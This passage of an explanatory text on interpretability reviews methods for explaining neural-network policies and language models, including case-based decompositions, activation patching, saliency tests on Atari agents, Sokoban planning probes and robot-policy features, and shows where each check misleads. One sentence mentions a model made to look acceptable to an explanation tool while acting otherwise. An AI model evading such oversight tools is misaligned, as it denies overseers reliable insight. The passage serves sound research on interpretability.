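The fitted scores are 1.2 for braking and 0.9 for turning, and the contributions add up to the margin of 0.3. Case 2 counts in favour of braking even though turning did better in it, because its weight is negative, which the derivation allows.

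The split accounts only for the fitted model, which treats the hidden layer as given. The training cases also shaped that layer. If the network learned to recognise trucks from a particular case, the split does not include that contribution.

### Four small tasks with constructed returns

Yan and colleagues tested the method on one artificial task and three that use real data:

| Task | Training inputs | Actions | Source of the returns |
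|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 500 points in a plane | Three abstract actions | 20 hidden cases, weighted by similarity |
| Bidding | 13,432 half-hour slots, with electricity load and time | Bid 25, 45 or 70 | An invented market price that depends on load |
| Adult Income | 24,129 people, with six facts about each | Conservative, standard or expanded approval | A formula based on income, education and capital gains, plus noise |
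| Default Credit | 24,000 credit-card clients, with 23 facts about each | Reduce, maintain or increase | A formula based on a risk score, plus noise |

The researchers constructed the returns in all four tasks, so they could calculate the return of every action in every case. "Real data" here refers only to the inputs.

The networks are small, with two or three hidden layers of at most 128 units. They are policies in the sense that they choose the highest-scoring action, but each decision is a single step with no effect on the next input. Mistakes therefore cannot build up as they do when a policy drives a car, and the experiments do not test anything that depends on a sequence of actions. The results for each task are averages over five networks trained from different random seeds.

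### Near-perfect totals and different cases

The controlled task has the widest range of checks. These are the results for the trained networks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the network's scores, R² | 0.9998 |
| Correlation of fitted scores with the function that generated the returns | 0.996 |
| Same action as the network | 98.8% |
| Inputs where the margin condition guarantees the same action | 94.3% |
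| Correlation of case contributions with a reference | 0.600 |
| Overlap of the top 30 cases with the reference, Jaccard | 0.390 |
| Same sign as the reference, among the method's top 30 | 82.8% |

The results are excellent in the first four rows, which cover total scores and the actions that follow from them, but much weaker in the last three, which cover individual cases. A Jaccard of 0.390 means that the two lists share about 17 of their 30 cases, far more than the roughly two expected by chance. About 13 of the method's top 30 cases are still missing from the reference list.

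The margin condition, which requires the fitted margin to be more than twice the largest score error, also held for most inputs in the other tasks:

| Task | Same action, all inputs | Condition holds | Same action where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% | 82.6% |
| Adult Income | 98.3% | 91.9% | 79.1% |
| Default Credit | 95.3% | 79.9% | 78.7% |

The condition held least often for Default Credit, where the fit was weakest for the action "maintain". The fitted and network scores for that action had a correlation of 0.956, compared with 0.998 for the other two actions.

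### Why the scores match so well

The design of the experiment makes a high R² likely whether or not the network works with cases, so the R² of 0.9998 is not strong evidence that it does.

The network's output layer is linear, meaning that it multiplies the numbers in the last hidden layer by weights and adds a constant. Yan and colleagues trained the network to minimise the squared error between its scores and the returns. The ridge fit minimises the squared error on the same returns, using the same hidden layer. If training has gone on long enough, the output layer is already close to the best linear fit, because otherwise changing its weights would reduce the error. The ridge fit therefore nearly recovers the output layer. The two differ slightly because the ridge fit has no constant, uses a different penalty and does not depend on when training stopped.

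This explanation predicts that reconstruction should be poor early in training and improve as the network's error falls. Yan and colleagues saved the networks at several stages and made a new fit each time:

| Passes through the training data | Network's squared error | R² | Same action | Top 30 weights shared with the final fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184.7 | −2,668 | 10.9% | About 18 |
| 100 | 84.7 | −7.9 | 78.0% | About 18 |
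| 500 | 2.7 | 0.981 | 93.5% | About 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.999 | 98.5% | About 25 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 1.000 | 99.2% | 30 |

The R² values fit the prediction. The early ones are very negative partly because a barely trained network's scores hardly vary, so even moderate errors are large relative to that variation.

Suppose someone made the returns meaningless by shuffling them among the training cases, then trained a large enough network until its output layer was again the best linear fit. R² would again be close to 1, and the formula would still express every decision as a sum over cases, although no case would contain useful information about which action to take. A high R² therefore cannot show that a network has learned to rely on relevant cases.

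Yan and colleagues did run a baseline, in which they replaced the trained hidden layer with other features and made the same fit:

| Features | R² against the trained network | Correlation with the generating function | Margin condition holds | Top-30 action consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | −1.06 | 0.393 | 3.0% | 0.611 |
| Random features | 0.77 | 0.869 | 40.4% | 0.927 |
| Untrained network | −0.67 | 0.059 | 10.9% | 0.885 |
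| Trained network | 0.9998 | 0.996 | 94.3% | 0.945 |

They conclude that training gives the hidden layer information that the fit needs to recover the scores, and the results support this. However, the trained features had an advantage, because the output layer computed the scores from those same features. The comparison also provides little evidence about cases because, as Yan and colleagues point out, the algebra gives an exact split into cases for all four sets of features, including the raw inputs, for which R² is below zero.

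The high R² is still useful because it shows that the fitted model approximates the network closely. If their scores were very different, there would be little point in decomposing the fitted model's scores.

Reconstruction would be a harder test for many reinforcement learning policies, because their output layers are not ridge fits to recorded returns. A deep Q-network usually has a linear output layer too, but it is trained partly on its own changing estimates rather than on a fixed table of returns. A policy trained by adjusting action probabilities need not estimate returns at all. A high R² for either kind of policy would therefore be more surprising and more informative. Default Credit may already be a mild example, because training on that task ended when held-out error stopped improving, possibly before the output layer reached the best fit.

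### Which cases come out on top

The last column of the previous table shows how easily a check on cases can give a flattering result. To calculate top-30 action consistency, Yan and colleagues took the 30 cases with the largest absolute weights and found each one's best action. They then held a weighted vote and compared the winner with the action the generating function ranked first. The untrained network's fitted scores had a correlation of only 0.059 with the generating function, but the network still scored 0.885 on this check, almost as high as the trained one.

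A likely reason is that nearby points in the plane tend to have the same best action. Any features that pick out nearby points will find cases that vote correctly, even if those features contain no learned information about returns. Someone who saw only the 0.885 might conclude that an untrained network bases its decisions on relevant cases.

The comparison with a reference is more demanding, but the reference has its own problem. For each of the 500 training cases, Yan and colleagues calculated

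exp(−d²/2) × [return of the best action − return of the runner-up],

where d is the distance between the case and the current input, and the generating function determines the two actions. This rule is sensible, but it did not produce the returns. The returns came from 20 hidden cases, which are not among the 500, so no training case has a true contribution that follows from how the task works. Yan and colleagues say this plainly and describe the result as agreement with a specified reference.

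The correlation of 0.600 is therefore hard to interpret. The method may have found the wrong cases, or the reference may be the wrong standard for this network. The reference gives every case a positive weight by design, while the method gave some cases negative weights for every input tested. The result still shows that two reasonable accounts of how cases support a decision can disagree about many of the leading cases, even when the fitted scores are almost perfect.

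The leading cases also keep changing after the scores have settled. After 500 passes through the training data, R² was 0.981, but only about 21 of the 30 cases with the largest weights were in the final list. After 1,000 passes, the fit and the network chose the same action for 98.5 per cent of inputs, but about five of the 30 cases would still change. About 18 of the final 30 were already in the list after a single pass, when the scores were useless, so more than half of the final list may reflect where the inputs lie, not what the network learned about returns.

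Noise in the recorded returns has a similar effect. Yan and colleagues kept the networks fixed, added random errors to the training returns and repeated the fit. When the errors had a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the returns, the contributions had a correlation of 0.953 with the originals, and the fitted model matched the network's action for 96.4 per cent of inputs. But the top-30 Jaccard fell to 0.687, or about 24 shared cases. At twice that noise, the model matched 94.5 per cent of actions, but the lists shared about 20 cases. The weights do not depend on the returns, so all the changes came from the return differences. Because the networks were not retrained, the test measures how sensitive the explanation is to errors in the records but not how training on those errors would change a network.

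### Same bid, different support

On the bidding task, Yan and colleagues also compared the network with an explicit case-based rule. The rule finds the 50 most similar training cases, gives them positive weights that fall with distance, and adds up their returns for each bid. The rule chose the same bid as the network for 95.9 per cent of inputs, but its scores for the "aggressive" bid, one of three, had a correlation of only 0.112 with the network's.

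Both figures can be right, because an action's score affects the choice only if it is close to the highest score. If the network scores the aggressive bid at −2 when the best bid scores 14, the rule could score it at −10 or +5 without changing the decision.

The rule's weights come from distances between inputs, not from the network's hidden layer, so this comparison does not test the decomposition. Yan and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that agreement on actions is not enough to call a network case-based. They then examine the signs of the weights that do come from the hidden layer.

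### Negative weights and thousands of small contributions

Every list of weights for 250 bidding inputs, 50 for each of five networks, contained negative values, and on average 44 per cent of the weights were negative. Yan and colleagues conclude that the weights cannot serve as relevances in the theory's sense, although the sum remains mathematically valid.

Setting the negative weights to zero might save the interpretation, but it also changes the scores. In the vehicle example, it removes case 2 and reduces the margin from 0.3 to 0.2, without changing the action. Yan and colleagues showed that each score changes by at most the total size of the negative weights multiplied by the largest return. For the bidding inputs, the median of this limit was 54 times the winning margin. The actual change could be much smaller, but the limit is too loose to show that removing the negative weights is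 harmless.

The signs rule out the case-based interpretation most readers would assume, in which cases more similar to the present one count for more. Other case-based interpretations remain possible because the 1997 extension of the theory allows negative similarities. But it is hard to believe that almost half of all recorded half-hours resemble Jim, whose good experiences are a reason to do the opposite.

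A worked example in the paper shows another difficulty. For one bidding input, the network scored the low bid at 13.908 and the medium bid at 7.353. The fitted scores were 14.062 and 6.068, a margin of 7.99. The largest score error was 1.285, so the margin condition guaranteed the same choice. Yan and colleagues listed three training cases that supported the low bid and three that opposed it:

| Cases shown | Contributions | Sum |
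|---|---|---|
| Three supporting | +0.1175, +0.1128, +0.1124 | +0.3427 |
| Three opposing | −0.4033, −0.3547, −0.2892 | −1.0472 |
| All six | | −0.7045 |

The six cases together favour the medium bid by about 0.70, while the fitted model favours the low bid by 7.99. The other 13,426 cases together favour the low bid by 8.70, an average of less than 0.001 each. The shortened list points to the wrong action, as the table of reward types did when comfort was left out, but here the decision depends on thousands of omitted entries instead of one.

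The contributions shown are also small compared with the error of the fit. The network's own margin was 13.908 − 7.353 = 6.555, so the fitted margin is too large by 1.44, more than three times the largest contribution in the list. Yan and colleagues warn that a short list gives only a partial view and that the decision follows from the sum over all cases.

### What happens when the supporting cases are removed

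Yan and colleagues tested whether removing the cases that most support an action reduces its margin. On the controlled task, they deleted the ten cases with the highest supporting contributions and repeated the fit. The margin fell by 0.0019 on a normalised scale (95 per cent confidence interval −0.0044 to 0.0082), which was not clearly different from zero or from the effect of removing ten random cases.

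Yan and colleagues explain that the decomposition describes the original fit, while removing cases produces a new one with different weights. The algebra of ridge regression shows how different the two questions are. Let eᵢ be the actual return difference in case i minus the fitted one. Deleting that case and repeating the fit lowers the margin by

αᵢ(x) eᵢ / [1 − αᵢ(xᵢ)].

The effect of deleting a case depends on the error eᵢ, not on the return difference. If the model predicts a case perfectly, deleting it changes nothing, however large its contribution, because the other cases already lead to the same prediction. The controlled networks fitted their training returns closely, so deletions should have small effects.

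Deleting a case that contributes in favour of an action can even raise that action's margin. In the vehicle example, case 2 contributes +0.1 in favour of braking. Its actual return difference is −1 and the fitted one is −1.125, so the error is 0.125. The formula gives −0.1 × 0.125 / 0.625 = −0.02, so deleting case 2 raises the margin from 0.30 to 0.32. It would therefore be wrong to read "supports braking" as "the vehicle would be less inclined to brake without this case".

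The experiment also did not retrain the network. Deleting the cases before training could change the hidden layer too, so the experiment's result does not show how much the network itself needed those cases.

### A second exact split of the same scores

There is an older way to split a network's output into training cases. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network with a linear output layer and a penalty on the size of that layer's weights. When training has converged, the effect of the penalty and the effect of the errors on the training cases must cancel out. The output weights are then a sum over training cases, and so is every output. Applied to the ridge fit that Yan and colleagues use, the same argument gives

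margin = Σᵢ (eᵢ/λ) × φ(xᵢ)·φ(x).

Here a case's contribution depends on its error and on how closely its hidden features match those of the present input. The two splits give different results for the vehicle:

| Case | Weight × return difference | Error × match of features | Fall in margin if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.50 |
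| Sum | +0.3 | +0.3 | Need not equal the margin |

Both splits add up exactly to the margin of 0.3. They have the same fitted scores, so reconstruction, action agreement and the margin condition give identical results for both and can't show which split to prefer.

On the controlled task, Yan and colleagues compared their contributions with three scores based on older methods, including a "representer-style" score that differs from the second split only by a constant factor. The top 30 cases by that score shared two to three cases with the reference (a Jaccard of 0.043), which is close to chance. The top 30 by their own contributions shared about 17. Two exact splits of the same margin, with the same R² of 0.9998, can therefore select very different cases.

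This does not make the second split wrong, because the reference favours the method of Yan and colleagues. Both the reference and their contributions multiply a similarity by a return difference. They acknowledge that error-based scores have a different purpose, which is to estimate how training examples change a model, and they do not present their method as a general replacement. The second split does have a practical drawback when λ is tiny. With λ = 0.00001, an error of 0.1 in a case with a feature match of 1 becomes a contribution of 10,000, which contributions from other cases have to cancel.

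The paper's abstract presents the decomposition as a way to trace choices back to supporting and opposing cases and to assess how reliable they are. The experiments support a weaker claim, that for these small networks a linear model on the last hidden layer usually makes the same choice and has nearly the same scores. They do not show that the network relied on the listed cases, since another exact decomposition lists different ones. To their credit, Yan and colleagues treat exact sums, case-based meaning and matching decisions as separate questions, and they report the negative weights and the failed removal test.

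### Tests that change the training data

Other research on training examples has relied more on changing the data. Yeh and colleagues also reported near-perfect reconstruction, with a correlation of almost 1 between the original and rebuilt outputs of an image classifier. They rightly called this a sanity check, since their theorem guarantees an exact sum once the output layer has converged.

Their stronger evidence came from a test with faulty labels. They flipped 40 per cent of the labels on pictures of cars and horses, then corrected labels in the order their method recommended and retrained the classifier. For the same number of pictures checked, the method found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the retrained classifier was more accurate. Both methods did better than checking pictures at random. The test used classifiers rather than policies, and it measured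 which cases affect a model's overall accuracy, not which ones explain a single decision.

Influence functions estimate how the error on a test input would change if training gave a case slightly more or less weight. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that they take the whole model into account, whereas the representer method depends only on the final layer's representation. The decomposition by Yan and colleagues has the same limitation. But in one of Yeh and colleagues' image experiments, influence functions gave every training case an influence of exactly zero for over 30 per cent of the test images, because the error barely changed near those inputs.

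*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, which traces a language model's answers to its training data. The language model is trained with a reward model, a second network that learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer. To explain a bad answer, the method expresses the answer's features in the reward model as a weighted average of training comparisons, adding the closest comparisons first until the average matches. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so their signs are easy to read. If no such average exists, the method explains the nearest point that has one, so the sum may not match the original answer.

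In one example, a model advised someone to wear leggings or high-rise jeans to a job interview at a coffee shop. The method traced this to a comparison in which people had preferred an answer about comfortable casual trousers. Many other training examples about clothes would sound convincing as explanations too.

Liu and colleagues tested the explanations by training the reward model to unlearn the training comparisons they had identified, then adjusting the language model to match. On the prompts with bad answers, the new model's answers beat the old ones 68.6 to 81.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model, the task and the judge. They take this as evidence of high fidelity. However, they compared the new models only with the originals, not with models that had unlearned an equal number of random comparisons and received the same extra training. Some of the improvement may have come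 from the extra training on those prompts, regardless of which comparisons the reward model unlearned.

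## Interventions on inputs and components

Making a reward model unlearn training comparisons produces a different model, so it tests an explanation only indirectly. An intervention is a more direct test because it changes an input or a component of the trained network itself. Someone who knows the real causes of a decision can predict the result of the intervention. If the vehicle braked because the truck was close, it should stop braking when the truck is farther away and nothing else has changed. An explanation that only fits past decisions may fail this test.

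### What recordings leave open

Suppose one layer of the vehicle's network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, which were equal in every recorded state, and the braking score was always 2a₁. Then every formula of the form

score = 2a₁ + t(a₂ − a₁)

fits the recordings perfectly, whatever the value of t, because the bracket is always zero. But t is also the amount by which the score changes if someone raises a₂ by 1 and leaves a₁ alone. The recordings therefore show neither the size of this effect nor its direction.

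Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* They assume that adding a linear function to any candidate for the network's behaviour gives another candidate. Under this assumption, no statistic computed from recorded activations and outputs can determine an intervention's effect if the average change the intervention makes lies even partly in a direction in which the recorded activations never vary.

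They also measured the problem in four pairings of a language model with a sparse autoencoder, by removing single features and checking whether the probability of the model's answer rose or fell. Among removals that had any effect, a linear model fitted to recordings predicted the right direction in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. The network's own gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each activation, predicted it correctly in 91 to 97 per cent. The fitted model could do worse than chance because it used only the last position in the text and predicted no change for features that were inactive there.

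A feature found by correlation is therefore only a candidate cause. Anyone with access to the network can go further and change the feature.

### Changing, removing and replacing

An input intervention is the simplest kind. The engineer picks a feature, such as the distance to the truck, and writes down the action that the explanation implies for a new value. The engineer then changes the distance from 30 to 60 metres while keeping the speed and the state of the neighbouring lane fixed, runs the network, and compares its action with the prediction. Camera images require more care, because a truck that is farther away also looks smaller and casts its shadow elsewhere.

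An ablation removes an internal component. The engineer runs the network normally, then runs it again on the same input with the component set to zero, to its average value, or to its value on some other input. The measured effect depends on which replacement is used. Suppose a component always lies between 4 and 6, averages 5, and adds its value directly to the braking score. When its value is 5.5, setting it to zero lowers the score by 5.5, while setting it to its average lowers the score by 0.5. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that zeroing can cause disruptions that never occur naturally in the model.

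Replacing activations, usually called activation patching, requires two inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ingredients: a clean input on which the behaviour occurs, a corrupted input on which it does not, a place in the network, and a number to measure. The engineer runs the network on both inputs and stores the activations from the clean run. The network then runs on the corrupted input again, but with the clean activation inserted at the chosen place. If M is the measured number,

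effect = M(corrupted run with the clean activation) − M(corrupted run).

For example, let M be the score for braking minus the score for keeping speed. M is 1.0 with the truck at 30 metres and −2.0 with the truck at 90 metres. If inserting one layer's activation from the 30-metre run into the 90-metre run raises M from −2.0 to 0.4, the effect is 2.4, or 80 per cent of the difference between the two runs.

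Ablation and replacement can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. If two components back each other up, like the two truck sensors in the earlier example, inserting the clean value of either one can restore braking, but removing either one changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two procedures measure quantities that are generally unrelated, and that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

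Such backups are common enough to cause problems in practice. In a preliminary check on language models, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it, partly because the model could recover the same information from other positions in the text. The researchers therefore used steering, which strengthens a feature instead of removing it. Steering avoids this problem, but it can push the network into states it would not reach on its own.

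### Testing claims about Atari agents

In 2019, few researchers who explained game-playing policies tested their explanations by intervening. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

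Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then altered the game itself using ToyBox, a version of Atari games whose internal state researchers can edit. They could move an object and have the game draw the new screen, whereas saliency methods typically blur or mask pixels, which produces images the game would never draw. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and computed three kinds of saliency map.

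In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A popular claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The saliency map did highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it became weaker when they moved the tunnel left and stronger when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlight therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which refutes the inference from the map that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels. The test doesn't settle whether the agent aimed at tunnels, because it measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

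In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to follow familiar paths. The researchers changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. All four altered how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the size of the effect varied. The score's saliency stayed close to its original course throughout. For one type of saliency map, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency were only 0.04 to 0.27. I read this as a partial success for the map, which correctly marked the score as something the agent depended on but did not show which changes to the score would do the most harm.

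The last claim was that nearby enemies were more salient because the agent had learned to avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency was weak and differed in direction from one enemy to another. For the fourth of the five enemies, saliency rose slightly at shorter distances, with a correlation of −0.275. When the researchers intervened to move that enemy, the correlation was −0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the intervention test was noisy, and its estimated slope of −0.011 was at least as steep as the recorded slope of −0.008, so it can rule out a strong effect but not one as weak as the recordings suggested.

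Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. The same applies to any decomposition that nobody has tested by changing the policy's inputs or components.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

The strongest evidence that internal components guide a policy's decisions comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained without an explicit model of the game had still learned to plan.

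They first trained linear classifiers to predict, from the network's activations, whether the agent would later step onto a given square, and from which direction. Other classifiers predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Classifiers given only a square's 32 activations did far better than ones given the board directly. These correlations show that the activations contained information about the agent's future moves, but the network might not have used that information to choose them.

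To find out, Bush and colleagues changed the activations. Each classifier has a vector for each possible answer, such as "the agent will never step here". They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for moving that way. The test counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, all made from 25 designs of each type by rotation and reflection. For comparison, the researchers added vectors of similar length from untrained classifiers:

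| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is better evidence than a fall in performance, which any damage to the network could cause, because the agent had to carry out a particular inferior plan and still finish the puzzle. But the random vectors also succeeded in some levels, and their results varied widely between the five sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The comparison is most convincing for the box's route in the last layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

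The experiment shows that the network acts on these representations. How it arrives at a plan is less certain. Bush and colleagues think it searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, but their evidence is mostly how the decoded plans develop. They also found that the decoded plans became more accurate when they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it was still searching.

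### Internal features of robot policies

Studies of robot policies from late 2026 range from correlation to direct tests of behaviour. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran the robot policy OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated tasks and looked for sparse autoencoder features that predicted whether a run would succeed. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and of the 30 in which feature 1578 was most active, 28 succeeded.

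Rogers and colleagues did not alter any of these features, and they call the resulting descriptions only "candidate causal explanations". Feature 480 was active when the robot stayed almost motionless near the object it was supposed to move. The feature may help cause the stall, or it may only be a response to it. Task difficulty could also make a feature correlate with failure. The policy succeeded in only 12 per cent of attempts to put two coffee pots on a stove, so a feature that only indicated this task would also predict failure. That cannot fully explain feature 480's link to failure, because its failed runs came from four tasks. However, only an intervention could show whether suppressing the feature would get the robot moving.

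*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports such a test, in which the researchers held one named feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 named movements, the feature clearly changed behaviour in the way its name implied, raising the share of steps in the named direction from 0–25 per cent to 92–100 per cent. Holding other features at the same multiple, or adding a random direction of equal size, never raised the share by more than 8 percentage points.

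On another policy, π0.5, the feature names were misleading. The feature named for movement in the +x direction was active when the policy was about to move that way, but holding it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36 per cent to 6 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for random features. Holding a feature associated with the opposite direction raised the share to 100 per cent, although the robot then failed every task. The researchers attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, because classifiers trained on labelled movements also pointed the wrong way. An engineer with only recordings would have predicted the wrong movement, an error that the proof by Guo and colleagues shows is possible.

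The researchers ran all of these tests in simulation, not on their physical robot. The tests also concerned individual movements, so they do not show that correcting a feature would prevent a failure the method attributes to it.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used activation replacement to study how π0.5 and a third policy, GR00T N1.7, respond to language. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and altered the written instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the text. They then inserted activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the altered one, and measured how far the predicted movement was from the recorded movement.

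GR00T and π0.5 both reacted strongly to a missing instruction and to reversed directions, but much less to an instruction that named an absent object. In GR00T, the effect was concentrated in early layers that receive information from the instruction, while in π0.5 it was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Changing the activations changed the policies' outputs, so the link between them is more than a correlation. However, the components were whole layers, not features with readable names, and the robot did not carry out the altered movements.

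The study also tested a method that uses less compute, estimating the effect of a replacement from the gradient. The estimates closely matched the effects of real replacements in GR00T but not in π0.5. Gradients worked well in the language models that Guo and colleagues tested, but for a policy it is safer to run the intervention itself.

### States the network never meets

An intervention can change the computation it is meant to reveal. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that replacing part of an activation can take a network outside its normal range. Suppose a layer has two activations whose natural values all lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. Replacing the second value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies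 outside the circle, at a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

To see how this can mislead, suppose the network adds

4 × max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1.5)

to the braking score. Inside the circle, a₁ + a₂ is never more than about 1.41, so this term is always zero. At (1, 1) it is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which may be enough to make the vehicle brake. An engineer who inserted the value of a₁ and saw the vehicle brake would conclude that a₁ normally causes braking. The result would be real, but it would depend on a part of the network that is never active on the road.

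Grant and colleagues measured how far activations depart from their natural values under three common methods, including replacing the original activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three produced activations that differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. Such a departure does not undermine a claim about behaviour if it has no effect on the later layers, for example because they multiply the changed direction by zero. Whether it matters depends on the claim, and an engineer can reduce the risk by using values close to those the network normally produces.

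These errors are accidental, but someone can also make a model look acceptable to an explanation tool while it acts otherwise.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use interventions to compare explanations, but if an intervention puts the network in an unnatural state, the comparison can favour the wrong explanation. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is thought to produce a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers keep the circuit intact, replace the signals on all other connections, and compare the output with that of the full network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They studied language models and small networks built for the purpose, not policies.

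They started with reference circuits for 14 tasks. Other researchers had worked out four of these by analysing pretrained language models, and the other ten came from small networks with known circuits. Geng and colleagues created alternatives by swapping anything from one component to 75 per cent of the circuit for components outside it, always keeping the size the same. For each circuit they measured:

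- Faithfulness: how close its output probabilities were to the full model's, with the outside signals replaced.
- Behaviour: how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. For one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they counted valid answers instead.

They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the worse behaviour. These are the shares of misranked pairs among the alternatives for the four language-model tasks:

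| Task | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Complete a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Complete a code description | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Complete an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The circuits and their measured behaviour were the same in every column, and only the replacement signals used for the faithfulness score changed. With zeros as the replacement signals on the year task, the score was no better than guessing at identifying the better circuit. When it was wrong, the higher-scoring circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

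The problem also affected circuits found by automatic search methods. With signals from other prompts, the score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits on the language-model tasks, depending on the method. A more thorough search would not help in these cases, because the better circuit was already available and the score ranked it lower.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement signals caused the misrankings, since the retained components received inputs they would not normally get. They selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals whose restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find that set and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections outside the circuits was enough.

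The 96 per cent figure is high partly because the search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair and needed only one to work. Interpreting it also requires knowing how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. "Worse" has a limited meaning too, because the standard Geng and colleagues used depended on an intervention, replacing the original signals with signals from other prompts, and because a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. The experiment still shows that a ranking of circuits can depend on what the researcher substitutes for the missing parts.

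### Splitting the weights

Most of the components discussed so far are parts of the input or of the activations. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead, since these are what perform the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column vector u and a row vector v:

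W = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + leftover.

For each input, a second network estimates how important each piece is on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance g may be multiplied by any number between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 must stay unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be partly or wholly removed. The goal of training is to find pieces such that only a few are important for any given input, and removing the others in any combination leaves the output almost unchanged.

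Requiring that the unimportant pieces be removable "in any combination" rules out some decompositions that a simpler test would accept. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would wrongly count both as unimportant. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so both matter. The requirement also rules out a decomposition that invents a separate piece for every training input. Such a decomposition could reproduce each output perfectly from the one piece made for that input, without describing how the network works, but the pieces made for other inputs would interfere if they were left in.

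There are too many combinations of pieces to test removing every one, so Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition with some random removals and some adversarial ones. An optimisation procedure adjusts the adversarial removals step by step to do as much damage as possible. The finished decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were important at any one position in a text.

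They then tested it by letting the adversarial search run for longer and measuring the divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, where 0 means that they are identical:

| Optimisation steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 adversarial steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces makes a drastic difference. Even without an adversary, the short explanation is only approximate. When the researchers kept just the important pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

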